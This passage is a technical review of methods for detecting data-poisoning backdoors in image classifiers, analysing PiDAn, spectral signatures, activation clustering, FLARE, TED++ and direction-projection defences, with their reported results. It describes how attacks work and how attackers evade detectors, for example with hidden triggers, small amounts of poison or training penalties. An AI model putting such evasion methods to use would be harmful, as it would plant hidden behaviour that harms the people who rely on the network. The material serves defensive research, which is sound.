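Although the poisoned examples vary less, $P$ still captures them. In the ImageNet experiments, a poisoned class has 800 authentic and 400 poisoned examples. After scaling, each has a squared length of one, so the poisoned examples contribute 400 of the 1,200 total. If $P$ comes from the same centred and scaled data and captures 95% of the total, only 60 remains. Even if all 60 belonged to the poisoned examples, $P$ would have removed 340 of their 400, or 85%. $P$ then cannot describe the authentic group alone, and whatever PiDAn detects lies in the remaining 5%.

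### A difference in means after all

The weights turn out to have a simple form. The paper does not point this out, but it follows from the optimisation problem in a few lines. Let $M = (I - PP^\top)X$, so that PiDAn maximises the squared length of $Ma$. The best weights $a^*$ satisfy $M^\top M a^* = \lambda^* a^*$, where $\lambda^*$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M^\top M$. Define $u = Ma^*/\sqrt{\lambda^*}$, which is a unit vector perpendicular to every column of $P$. Then

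$$a^* = \frac{M^\top u}{\sqrt{\lambda^*}} = \frac{X^\top u}{\sqrt{\lambda^*}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_i^* = \frac{x_i \cdot u}{\sqrt{\lambda^*}} .$$

Each weight is therefore the example's score on a single direction $u$, divided by a constant. This direction is the leading component of what remains after the first $k$ components are removed. If $P$ comes from the same matrix $X$, then $u$ is component $k+1$.

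The average weights of the poisoned and authentic examples differ by $(\bar x_p - \bar x_a)\cdot u/\sqrt{\lambda^*}$, where $\bar x_p$ and $\bar x_a$ are the means of the two groups. The weights can form one cluster of poisoned examples and one of authentic examples only if these means differ along $u$, so a difference in the orientation of the two groups' subspaces is not enough.

Suppose 1,000 authentic examples lie on a horizontal line through the origin and 50 poisoned ones lie on a vertical line, with 25 at one unit above the origin and 25 at one unit below. The two subspaces are perpendicular, so they are as different as possible. PiDAn removes the horizontal direction, gives every authentic example a weight of zero, and gives the poisoned examples weights of 0.14 and −0.14. K-means then puts half of the poisoned examples in their own cluster and leaves the other half with the authentic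 ones. If all 50 poisoned examples were above the origin, PiDAn would find all of them. Clustering the absolute values of the weights would separate the poisoned examples in both cases, but PiDAn clusters the weights themselves.

PiDAn differs from the older methods mainly in which directions it searches for the gap between the means. Tran and colleagues score examples on the first component, whereas PiDAn discards the top components. This is a crude form of whitening, since it removes the high-variance directions instead of scaling them down. It also discards the signal if the gap lies along one of those directions.

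Scaling the vectors to length one also helps. If the vertex of Fujimoto's V is at the origin, scaling collapses each arm to a single point, and the two arms have different means.

A simulation in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) suggests why a backdoor might leave a gap in directions with little variance. It used two classes of points drawn from normal distributions in the plane, with a variance of 3 along the line between the class means and 0.5 perpendicular to it. A fifth of the data was poisoned, with triggers at several angles. The backdoor worked best when the trigger was perpendicular to the line. Clean data vary least in that direction, but the class means also do not differ along it, so the simulation does not show which property matters. The triggers also shifted raw inputs, not learned representations.

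### Why the SVM did worse than PiDAn

K-means on a list of numbers amounts to choosing a cut-off, and a cut-off on $x \cdot u$ is a hyperplane, so PiDAn separates the groups with a hyperplane in the space of scaled representations. On traffic signs, at least 97.5% of poisoned examples were on one side of this hyperplane and at least 86.6% of authentic ones were on the other. An SVM trained on the same data with the correct labels should separate the groups almost as well, but the reported SVM accuracies are 68% to 77%.

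The SVM probably had less information. In one of the paper's figures, an SVM is applied to the first two principal components of the traffic-sign data, which are among those PiDAn removes. The paper does not specify which inputs produced the reported accuracies. If they were these two components, the low accuracies show only that the groups overlap there. Tang and colleagues' attack with cover images also produced groups that overlapped in two components but remained separable in the full representation. The SVM may instead have used unscaled representations, in which case scaling accounts for some of PiDAn's advantage.

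### The grouping bound

Wang and colleagues offer one theoretical guarantee, which is that similar examples receive similar weights:

$$|a_i^* - a_j^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho_{ij})}{\lambda^*}} .$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of the two examples. The paper describes $\lambda^*$ as the square of the largest eigenvalue, but the proof uses the eigenvalue itself. Its reported values are between 15 and 30.

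For a class of 1,200 examples, the bound is loose. The squares of the weights add up to one, so a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt{1200}$, or 0.029. With $\lambda^* = 20$, the bound is smaller than a typical weight only if the similarity is above 0.99. At a similarity of 0.9, the bound still allows the weights to differ by 0.1, more than three times the typical weight.

The bound limits how far apart the weights of similar examples can be. Giving every example the same weight would satisfy it, so the bound can't show that poisoned and authentic examples receive different weights, and any gap between the two groups has to come from the data.

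### Detection rates

Wang and colleagues used AlexNet on 20 ImageNet classes, with 4,096 units in the layer that PiDAn examined. For the 43 classes of German traffic signs, they used the same small network design as in their flattening measurements, with 512 units in that layer. They tried ten random pairs of source and target classes on ImageNet and three chosen pairs of traffic signs, such as stop signs that the network was meant to misclassify as a speed limit of 60.

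The experiments used the ordinary BadNets attack, Tang and colleagues' attack with cover images, and the hidden-trigger attack. In the hidden-trigger attack, the poisoned images look like ordinary images of the target class, but the attacker adjusts their pixels so that their representations lie close to those of source images with the trigger. The trigger never appears in the training data.

The table gives PiDAn's results at the strictest of three thresholds for flagging a class. The last two columns give the shares of examples PiDAn flagged within a poisoned class.

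| Dataset | Attack | Poisoned classes found | Clean classes flagged | Poisoned examples flagged | Authentic examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Hidden trigger | 88.0% | 2.1% | 95.8% | 4.4% |
| ImageNet | Cover images | 98.0% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 3.0% |
| ImageNet | BadNets | 100% | 1.6% | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Traffic signs | Hidden trigger | 96.7% | 5.2% | 97.7% | 12.0% |
| Traffic signs | Cover images | 96.7% | 5.5% | 97.5% | 13.4% |
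| Traffic signs | BadNets | 100% | 4.0% | 98.5% | 11.9% |

After the defender removed the flagged examples and retrained, the attack success rate across the 13 pairs fell from 71–97% to 0–13%.

False alarms are more common than the threshold implies. Its nominal confidence is 99.9%, which would mean flagging one clean class in a thousand. With 42 clean traffic-sign classes, a rate of 5% means about two false alarms per network, and each time the defender would discard a cluster of authentic examples.

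The weights of a clean class aren't normally distributed. When Wang and colleagues tested networks with only two classes, the likelihood-ratio statistic was between 26 and 119 for clean classes and between 360 and 1,104 for poisoned ones. A mixture of two normal distributions has three more free parameters than a single one, so by the chi-square rule that the paper cites, any value above 16.3 would reject the single distribution at 99.9% confidence. Every clean class exceeded this value, so PiDAn depends on comparing many classes, most of which have to be clean.

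Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who trains the network to give poisoned and authentic examples similar representations, and PiDAn still flagged the poisoned class.

### The comparison with older detectors

PiDAn did better than spectral signatures, activation clustering and SCAn in the same paper, but the comparison exaggerates its lead.

Wang and colleagues tested spectral signatures by removing the 15% of examples with the highest scores. In an ImageNet class of 1,200 examples, that is 180, so even a perfect ranking would have left 220 of the 400 poisoned examples. The 15% limit suits a class with at most 10% poison, since Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times the assumed amount of poison. Over the ten pairs, an average of 101 of the 180 removed examples were poisoned, compared with 60 for a random choice. The number was 174 for one pair and zero for another. Spectral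 signatures were therefore unreliable on these networks, but removing so few examples also contributed to the failure to repair them.

SCAn and PiDAn found the poisoned traffic-sign classes equally often, with about the same rate of false alarms. On ImageNet, PiDAn found slightly more of the poisoned classes and raised fewer false alarms. The methods differed much more in finding individual examples. On traffic signs, SCAn flagged 33% to 35% of the poisoned examples and about 52% of the authentic ones, which is worse than picking at random. With its two clusters swapped, it would have flagged about 66% of the poisoned examples and 48% of the authentic ones. Evidently, either SCAn had divided these classes in a way unrelated to the poison, or the implementation had a fault. SCAn was also much slower, taking 11.2 hours on ImageNet compared with PiDAn's 124 seconds.

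Activation clustering found between 71% and 83% of the poisoned examples, and Chen and colleagues' silhouette score could not reliably distinguish poisoned classes from clean ones. The method has performed better in other tests. In a comparison in *RPP* (2026), it flagged 97.8% of BadNets examples and 2.8% of authentic ones, whereas Wang and colleagues report at most 80.3% for this attack. The settings differ, so neither figure is wrong, but they show how much a baseline's results can vary between set-ups.

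### Less poison and fewer clean images

Adding 400 poisoned examples to a class with 800 authentic ones makes a third of the class poisoned. The traffic-sign experiments added 800 poisoned examples, nearly as many as the authentic images in an average class. Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE with as little as about 2% of the class poisoned.

When Wang and colleagues reduced the poisoned examples to 5% of the number of authentic ones, about 40 in an ImageNet class, the anomaly index fell to about 2, below the threshold of 3 at which PiDAn flags a class. They consider such attacks less dangerous because the attack success rate also falls, to 65% on ImageNet and 80% on traffic signs. But the traffic-sign rate is close to the 84.1% that their hidden-trigger attack achieved on traffic signs with far more poison. Lowering the threshold to 2 would make PiDAn flag between 10% and 13% of clean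 classes.

PiDAn's detection rate also depends on how many clean images are available for centring. On ImageNet, it detected 63% of the classes poisoned with BadNets when there were 0.2% as many clean images as authentic training images, 81% at 1% and 100% at 10%. On traffic signs, 0.6% was enough to detect at least 90% of poisoned classes, whichever attack was used.

The centring may itself affect $u$. Wang and colleagues do not specify how they centre the data used to compute $P$. Suppose they subtract the class's own mean, as principal component analysis normally does, while $X$ is centred on the mean of the clean images. Poison moves the class mean by $e\Delta$, where $e$ is the poisoned share and $\Delta$ is the gap between the means of the poisoned and clean images. Every column of $X$ then contains this offset, which pulls $u$ towards whatever part of the gap $P$ has not removed.

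This would explain why the anomaly index on traffic signs stayed between 34.5 and 37.5 when Wang and colleagues raised the share of variance that $P$ captures from 95% to 99%. The result is otherwise puzzling, because if $u$ were component $k+1$, each setting would use a different component, and all of them would have to separate the groups about equally well.

The offset may also help explain why PiDAn struggles with small amounts of poison. Its contribution to the matrix that PiDAn analyses grows with $e^2$, so for a gap of the same size it is 49 times smaller with 40 poisoned examples than with 400. With few clean images, error in the estimated mean adds another offset in a direction unrelated to the poison.

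PiDAn's high detection rates may not carry over to newer networks. AlexNet was already a decade old when the PiDAn paper appeared, and independent tests of the method are hard to find. *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, retested selected methods on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, and they performed substantially worse than originally reported.

### Later methods that use subspaces

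Yang and colleagues use the idea in class subspace orthogonalization, a method for inspecting a trained network without its training data. For each class, an existing detector searches for an input that gives the class the largest possible lead over all others, and it flags the class if that lead is unusually large. But a class with strong features of its own can have a large lead without any backdoor, so the new method uses ten clean images per class to penalise inputs whose representations point in the same direction as those of the class.

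The reasoning is exact for a linear classifier if the weights of each clean class are a linear combination of its own training examples. An input perpendicular to all those examples then scores zero for every clean class. The target class's weights also include a poisoned example, and if part of that example lies outside the span of the authentic ones, some input perpendicular to the authentic examples still gets a positive score. But with thousands of examples in a layer of a few hundred units, the authentic examples can span the whole space, so no perpendicular input exists. A penalty avoids this problem because it discourages overlap without requiring the input to be exactly perpendicular.

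On CIFAR-10, with 0.1% of the training set poisoned and a small patch as the trigger, the penalty raised the share of trials in which the detector found the right target class from 66% to 96%. With a warping trigger and 5% of the training set poisoned, the share rose only from 0% to 20%.

Yang and colleagues also report a measurement close to the missing angles. They made a trigger from pieces of a dog's face, with dog as the target class, and measured the average cosine similarity between triggered images and clean dogs on the features that identify dogs. It was 0.40 with the trigger blended in weakly and 0.64 with it blended in strongly, compared with about 0.67 between clean dogs. Triggered images can therefore point in a different direction from the target class, by an amount that depends on the trigger. However, an average cosine combines position and orientation, so it does not show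 whether the subspaces differ.

*A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) suggests applying a similar score to each example in a suspicious cluster when the training data are available, which would turn the method into a search for poisoned examples. *TED++* (2025) instead computes one number per layer for each input, measuring how far the input departs from clean examples at that layer. It fits a subspace to the sequences of numbers from clean inputs and flags inputs whose sequences lie far from that subspace. Five clean images per class were enough for this.

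A subspace fitted to triggered images can show roughly how many dimensions a backdoor uses. In *Lightweight Spectral Subspace Filtering for Trojan-Resilient AI Inference Engines*, Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) assume the defender already has images with the attacker's triggers. They subtract the average clean activation from the activations of these images and compute the main directions of the differences. In a CIFAR-10 network with four triggers, the strongest direction accounted for only 10.7% of the differences' total squared length. The attack success rate was 50% after suppressing that direction and 1.9% after suppressing ten directions. The differences also contain ordinary variation between images, so the triggers may need fewer than ten. But a detector like PiDAn, which scores every example on a single direction, could miss a trigger whose shift is perpendicular to that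 direction.

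## Where in the network poisoned and authentic examples diverge

Most detectors of poisoned examples examine a single layer, usually the last one before the class scores. Training makes the representations of images with the same label similar in that layer, regardless of why the images have that label. In the first layers, the representation of a stop sign with a sticker is still much like that of any other stop sign. The difference between poisoned and authentic examples may therefore be largest in a layer between the first few and the last, and a detector at the last layer could miss poisoned examples that would be easy to find a few layers earlier.

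### Similarity to the target class at each layer

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, looked for this peak in networks with known backdoors. They trained ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, a smaller network designed for phones, on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, using six attacks. BadNets adds a small square, Blended mixes faint noise into the whole image, and WaNet warps the image slightly. IAD and ISSBA use a different trigger for each image, visible in IAD and invisible in ISSBA. The sixth, a label-consistent attack, alters only images of the target class.

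At each layer $l$, they averaged the representations of some clean images of the target class to obtain a centre $c_l$. They then measured the cosine similarity between this centre and the representation $a_l(x)$ of a test image:

$$s_l(x) = \frac{a_l(x)\cdot c_l}{\lVert a_l(x)\rVert\,\lVert c_l\rVert}.$$

This is closely related to a subspace test. The share of the representation's squared length that lies outside the line through the origin and $c_l$ is $1 - s_l^2$. For the vector (3, 1) and a centre at (1, 1), the similarity is 0.894, so a fifth of the squared length lies outside the line. If a layer has no negative activations, ranking images by similarity is the same as ranking them by their residual from a one-dimensional class subspace.

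The gap between the average similarities of triggered and ordinary images grew with depth, peaked in the second half of the network and then narrowed. Jebreel and colleagues call the layer with the largest gap the critical layer. Ordinary images moved towards the centre of their class first, and triggered images caught up a few layers later. With BadNets on MobileNetV2 and traffic signs, the two averages were similar by the last layer before the classifier.

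### Finding the layer with clean images

A defender has no known triggered images and so cannot measure this gap. Jebreel and colleagues instead use clean images of each class. They compute the images' average similarity to their own centre at each layer in the second half of the network, and choose the layer where this average rises most from the layer before. If the averages at four successive layers are 0.60, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.90, they choose the third. They reason that this layer contributes most to assigning clean images to their class, and that the trigger has not yet taken full effect there.

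The critical layer was usually the chosen layer or one of the two before it. The exception was the warping trigger on MobileNetV2 and traffic signs. To allow for such misses, the detector adds up an image's similarities at all three layers and flags the image if the sum is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images of the predicted class.

These are the averages over the six attacks, with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV2 on traffic signs:

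| Dataset | Detector | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Activation clustering | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SCAn | 79.9% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Layer-wise similarity | 98.1% | 1.3% |
| Traffic signs | Activation clustering | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| Traffic signs | SCAn | 45.6% | 6.6% |
| Traffic signs | Layer-wise similarity | 100.0% | 5.9% |

If the sums were normally distributed, a cut-off at 2.5 standard deviations would flag 0.6% of clean images. The rate on traffic signs is almost ten times higher. Poor estimates of the average and the spread may be part of the reason, because the defender there had 1,263 clean images for 43 classes, or about 29 per class.

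This comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer, because the detectors differ in other ways too. Jebreel and colleagues isolated it in a second experiment by running each detector twice against BadNets on traffic signs, once on features from the last layer before the classifier and once on features from the layers chosen by their rule.

| Detector | Triggered images flagged, last layer | Triggered images flagged, chosen layers | Clean images flagged, last layer | Clean images flagged, chosen layers |
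|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0.3% | 96.3% | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| SCAn | 46.1% | 86.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Layer-wise similarity | 1.3% | 99.99% | 4.9% | 6.2% |

Activation clustering went from useless to good when applied at a different layer, with no change to the clustering. Older detectors may therefore have failed in some cases because researchers applied them at the wrong layer.

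However, the last layer is not always a bad choice. On CIFAR-10, Jebreel and colleagues tested their score on each of ResNet-18's ten layers separately. Judging by how they count layers, layer 9 is the last block before the classifier and layer 10 contains the class scores. The table shows the share of triggered images flagged.

| Attack | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Three layers combined |
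|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.0% | 68.8% | 98.1% | 59.8% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| IAD | 78.7% | 88.8% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 2.4% | 99.1% |

The last block is almost as good as the best layer for detecting IAD, but moving from layer 8 to layer 9 loses more than a third of the WaNet detections. The class scores are useless for detecting either attack, as expected, because the experiment includes only triggered images that the network assigned to the target class.

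Jebreel and colleagues also found that direction separated triggered images from clean ones better than distance did. They repeated the test for IAD using Euclidean distance to the class centre. With a cut-off at two standard deviations, distance flagged 70.8% of triggered images and 4.7% of clean ones, while cosine similarity flagged 99.8% and 3.9%. This agrees with Granziol's finding that triggered images can lie closer to the target mean than many authentic images do. Because cosine similarity compares each image with a single direction, these results do not show whether poisoned examples occupy a subspace of several dimensions that differs from the authentic one.

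An attacker who controls the training can try to evade this detector by penalising the angle between triggered images and the centres of the target class. In a test with BadNets on CIFAR-10, the penalty had weight $\beta$ and the ordinary loss had weight $1-\beta$. At $\beta = 0.9$, the network was still 90.3% accurate on clean images, and the layer-wise method flagged 94.2% of triggered images, compared with 26.2% for activation clustering and none for SCAn. At $\beta = 0.91$, the layer-wise method flagged only 24.2%, but accuracy also fell, to 80.0%. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li say in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis (Extended Abstract)* that this drop in accuracy is large enough for a user to reject the network. A user can notice the drop on CIFAR-10 because the expected accuracy is well known, but the buyer of a network for a new task may have nothing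 to compare it with.

All these tests used images given to an already trained network, not the examples it was trained on. A defender could use the same score to clean a training set, but the best layer might differ because representations of training images are usually more compressed than those of new images.

### When every class is a target

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examined training examples and included attacks with more than one target class, which force the network to do more than link a trigger to one label. An all-to-all attack labels each triggered image as the next class, so airplanes are labeled "automobile" and automobiles are labeled "bird". An untargeted attack gives each poisoned image a random label.

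Hou and colleagues poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set and used t-SNE to plot the representations of 2,000 random training images at several layers of a ResNet-18. For both the all-to-all and untargeted versions of BadNets, poisoned and clean images were visibly separate in shallow and middle layers, though in the all-to-all version the separation faded in deeper ones. For the all-to-all version of WaNet, the plots showed little separation at most layers.

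These plots include all ten labels, which makes the fading hard to interpret. Deep layers group images by label, and an all-to-all attack spreads the 200 poisoned images over every label, about 20 in each. Even if the poisoned images formed a distinct clump within each label, the plot would show ten small red clumps beside ten large blue ones. A defender who searches one label at a time might still find the poisoned images.

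The results for activation clustering suggest that this may have happened. Hou and colleagues report that in the seven all-to-all attacks, it flagged almost none of the poisoned images but about 10% of the clean ones. The training set had 45,000 clean images, so 10% is about 4,500, the number of clean images expected per label. Retraining without the flagged images reduced accuracy from about 93% to between 83% and 84%, about the drop expected if the network had lost one of its ten classes. The most likely explanation is that the clustering separated the clean images of one label from the poisoned ones and then discarded the wrong cluster. If so, the two groups were separable at the last hidden layer, at least for that label.

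### What a t-SNE plot can show

If the poisoned images form their own clump on a t-SNE map, most of them probably have other poisoned images as neighbours in the full space, which is good evidence that poisoned and authentic images differ. But t-SNE does not preserve angles or long distances, so the map can't show whether the two groups have different means, lie in different subspaces, or both. A defender also wouldn't know which images are poisoned, so they would see the map without the colours that distinguish the groups.

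A map without separate clumps is only weak evidence that the groups are alike. Suppose two groups of points in 512 dimensions each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their means are 4 apart along one direction. A cut-off halfway between the means along that direction misclassifies only 2.3% of the points. But the typical distance between two points is 32.0 within a group and 32.2 across groups, a difference much smaller than the random variation in these distances. Many of a point's nearest neighbours therefore belong to the other group, so a map based on neighbours will mix the two groups.

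### Combining unusual activations from all layers

FLARE, the detector that Hou and colleagues propose, doesn't rely on one layer. In a convolutional network, each layer produces a set of feature maps, grids that record how strongly one filter responds at each position in the image. Most modern networks also store the usual mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of each map. FLARE uses these to convert every activation $a$ into a density,

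$$\hat a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

and keeps the lowest value in the map. (The published formula omits the square, but the accompanying explanation requires it.) With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the activations 0.5, −1 and 4 have densities of 0.352, 0.242 and 0.0001, so FLARE keeps the last. The result is one number per feature map, which records how unusual the map's most unusual activation is. Joining these numbers across all layers gives the representation that FLARE clusters.

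FLARE looks for two clusters across the whole training set rather than within each label. This works only if clean images of different classes form a single cluster, so FLARE drops the deepest layers one by one until the largest cluster stays intact over a wide enough range of densities. It then splits the data into two clusters and flags the one that stays intact over the wider range, because images that share a trigger should be packed closely. Hou and colleagues call dropping layers "subspace selection", although it selects layers rather than linear subspaces. In a test aimed at attacks like WaNet, dropping layers reduced the false positive rate from 20.15% to zero.

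In tests against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, FLARE flagged at least 95.8% of the poisoned images for every attack except untargeted WaNet, where it flagged 80.5%. It flagged at most 0.27% of clean images and needed no images known to be clean. For the all-to-all WaNet attack, it flagged 95.8% of the poisoned images and no clean ones, although the plots had shown little separation at most layers. FLARE may have combined weak differences across many layers, or the lowest density in each map may separate poisoned from clean images better than the raw activations do. Hou and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

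The good results depend on a threshold for how long the largest cluster must hold together. With the label-consistent attack, raising the threshold from 0.03 to 0.04 increased the share of clean images flagged from zero to 33.9%. At 0.05, the method also flagged 40.7% of clean images with the all-to-all BadNets attack. Hou and colleagues used 0.02 in their experiments. A defender with a different network would have to find a suitable value without knowing which images are poisoned.

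### Following an example through the layers

*TED++* uses all layers to screen the inputs of a trained network. It builds on TED, an earlier method that computes a rank for the input at every layer. The defender sorts a set of clean images by their distance from the input at that layer, and the rank is the position of the first image whose label matches the network's prediction. If the network predicts "ship" and the nearest clean images are a dog, two cats and a ship, in that order, the rank is 4. An ordinary image of a ship should have a low rank at most layers. An image of a dog with a trigger that makes the network predict "ship" should have other dogs as neighbours in the early layers, and ships only near the end.

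The weakness of this ranking is that it ignores how far away the nearest neighbour is. A triggered image may have moved well outside the region of clean ships and still get a perfect rank of 1 because its closest clean image is a ship. TED++ therefore estimates the usual distance between neighbouring clean images at each layer and uses it to define a tube around each class. An input outside the tube gets the worst possible rank, which is 50 when there are ten classes with five clean images each.

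This correction came from maps of a CIFAR-10 network with a Trojan-type backdoor. The maps, made with a neighbour-preserving method similar to t-SNE, showed triggered and clean images together in the early layers, apart in the middle layers, and together again near the output. Jebreel and colleagues measured similarity in the full representation space and found curves of the same general shape, which makes the pattern more credible.

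The table gives the average AUROC over nine attacks. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, traffic signs | TED++, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

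The tube helps most when clean images are scarce, but it doesn't help against every attack. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, plain ranking did better against Blended (0.99 versus 0.92) and WaNet (0.97 versus 0.92). On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, TED++ averaged 0.89 over four attacks. With five clean images per class, only 11 of the 22 published values are above 0.95, although the paper describes its scores as above that level in almost all cases.

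*TED++* also claims more broadly that poisoned inputs inherently take a different path through the network than clean ones. Testing nine attacks can't establish this. In four of them, the attacker controlled the training as well as the data, but none was designed to keep triggered images inside the tube at every layer.

### Directions that the classifier barely uses

Even at one layer, triggered and clean images may differ only along certain directions. This must be true of a backdoor that Evans and Tanner (2026) analyse in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*. The attacker trains the network so that the trigger has no effect until someone compresses the weights to save memory.

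The compression is a low-rank approximation. One can write the weights of the last layer as a sum of simple terms, $W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where the $v_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of representations, the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of class scores, and the strengths $\sigma_i$ are in decreasing order. Compression retains the first $k$ terms and discards the rest. For an image with representation $z$, this lowers the lead of the correct class over the runner-up by

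$$s_k = \sum_{i>k} \sigma_i\,(\delta\cdot u_i)(v_i\cdot z),$$

where $\delta$ is the vector that subtracts the runner-up's score from the correct one. The prediction changes if $s_k$ is greater than the original lead.

Suppose that for a triggered image, the retained terms contribute −1 to the correct class's lead and the discarded terms contribute 3. The full network classifies the image correctly with a lead of 2, but after compression the lead is −1 and the backdoor is active. For a clean image with contributions of 4 and 0.2, compression only reduces the lead from 4.2 to 4.

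If $z$ has no component along the discarded $v_i$, then $s_k$ is zero and compressing this layer changes nothing. So if compressing the last layer activates a backdoor, triggered images must have some component along the discarded directions. The squared lengths of the retained and discarded parts of $z$ add up to the squared length of its projection onto all the $v_i$, so a defender could measure the discarded share of each image and flag unusually high values. This isn't guaranteed to work, because clean images can also have large discarded parts, as long as these parts barely affect the lead or the lead is large enough to survive their removal.

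This result does not carry over to ordinary backdoors, which have to change the scores of the uncompressed network and can do so through its strongest directions. The discarded directions also differ from those PiDAn searches, because PiDAn removes the directions in which the representations vary most, whereas compression keeps the directions the classifier weights most heavily. In a network with ten classes and 512 units in the last hidden layer, $W$ has at most ten terms, so at least 502 directions have no effect on the class scores. A difference between poisoned and authentic examples in those directions would not show up in either the retained or the discarded part of $W$.

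### Choosing a layer without labels

A network does not have a single subspace of poisoned examples. In Jebreel and colleagues' ResNet-18, their score failed to detect the warping trigger at layer 6, detected it almost perfectly at layer 8 and did much less well at layer 9. Activation clustering easily found BadNets examples at the usual layer on CIFAR-10, though with many false alarms, but could barely detect them on traffic signs with MobileNetV2. A researcher who knows which examples are poisoned can pick the best layer afterwards, but a defender has to choose beforehand or use a more demanding method that avoids the choice.

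Adding up scores from several layers dilutes the signal. Suppose triggered images differ from clean ones by 4 standard deviations at one layer, and not at all at two others. If the random variation at the three layers is independent and equally large, the difference in the sum is $4/\sqrt{3}$, or about 2.3 standard deviations. This may be why combining three layers detected 91.0% of WaNet images, while layer 8 alone detected 98.1%.

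The defender could instead run a detector at every layer and use the most suspicious result. This keeps the signal strong but adds false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags a clean class 5% of the time at each of ten layers, and the errors are independent, it will flag that class at least once about 40% of the time. Errors at neighbouring layers are probably correlated, which would make the true rate lower, but there is no formula for calculating it.

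To set a stricter threshold, the defender needs to know how extreme the results get without poison. The defender can measure this on clean images of each class, if enough are available. Comparing each class with the others, as SCAn and PiDAn do, is unreliable against an all-to-all attack, because such an attack poisons every class.

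## Experiments that remove or suppress directions

A plot can show that triggered and clean images have different representations, but not whether the later layers use the difference. To test this, researchers change the representations along one direction inside a trained network and observe the output. If this intervention stops the backdoor without affecting other predictions, the network must have relied on that direction for the backdoor.

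If the network moves triggered images to exactly where authentic images of the target class lie, as the unconstrained features model predicts, the direction of this move also distinguishes the target class from the source class. Removing it would stop the backdoor, but the network could no longer recognise the target class. Unless the target class keeps its accuracy, an intervention is therefore not evidence that poisoned and authentic examples differ. Average accuracy over all classes can hide a loss in the target class, since one class in 100 accounts for only one percentage point.

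### Subtracting a shift or deleting a coordinate

Take $n$ clean images $x_i$ and their triggered versions $x_i'$, and let $h(x)$ be the representation of $x$ at some layer. The backdoor direction at that layer is

$$r = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i') - h(x_i)\big),$$

which equals the mean of the triggered representations minus the mean of the clean ones. Detectors such as spectral signatures depend on a different quantity, the gap between poisoned and authentic examples with the same label. In a network that merges those two groups completely, $r$ is large and the gap is zero.

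One way to intervene is to subtract $r$. In the earlier sticker example, $r$ was (0.5, 2). Subtracting it from the triggered points (3, 2) and (2, 3) gives (2.5, 0) and (1.5, 1), close to the original points (3, 0) and (1, 1).

The other way is to project the direction $r$ out, replacing $h$ with $h - \hat r\hat r^\top h$, where $\hat r = r/\lVert r\rVert$. This removes the trigger's shift along $\hat r$ however large it is, but it also removes any ordinary variation along $\hat r$.

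### Vision transformers

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) applied the projection to a network's weights. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the others, and the network predicts the class from the final value of CLS. Each layer adds its output to the tokens' current values. To keep the direction $\hat r$ out of the tokens, Karayalçin and colleagues replaced the embedding matrix and every output matrix $W$ with $W - \hat r\hat r^\top W$. This technique comes from research on language models.

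The networks had 12 blocks and came from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacked models. The attacks had poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images. The table gives averages before and after the projection for the 33 networks with an attack success rate of at least 90%.

| Dataset | Networks | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
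| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% → 0.3% | 95.4% → 93.9% | 2.3% → 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% → 15.9% | 78.6% → 78.0% | 2.6% → 51.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% → 1.3% | 70.7% → 70.4% | 0.8% → 56.4% |

Every attack's success rate fell below 5% except that of the Blended attack on CIFAR-100. At most three of the 13 CIFAR-100 networks can have had the Blended backdoor, one for each poisoning rate, so the average success rate of 15.9% across all 13 implies that Blended still succeeded on more than half of triggered images.

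Only the CIFAR-10 accuracy figures show that triggered images and authentic images of the target class differ along $\hat r$. If the whole CIFAR-10 drop of 1.5 points came from the target class, that class would lose about 15 points, and the network would still recognise most of its images. On CIFAR-100, a network that never predicted the target class would lose only about 0.8 points on average, and the actual drop was 0.6. On Tiny ImageNet, such a network would lose 0.35 points, and the actual drop was 0.3. On these two datasets, the network could therefore have lost most of its ability to recognise the target class.

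Karayalçin and colleagues also added and subtracted $r$ at a single layer, without tuning the strength. Adding it to all tokens made the model assign 93.7% of clean images to the target class, and subtracting it from all tokens restored the correct class for 53.8% of triggered images. Changing only the CLS token lowered these figures to 67.6% and 21.3%.

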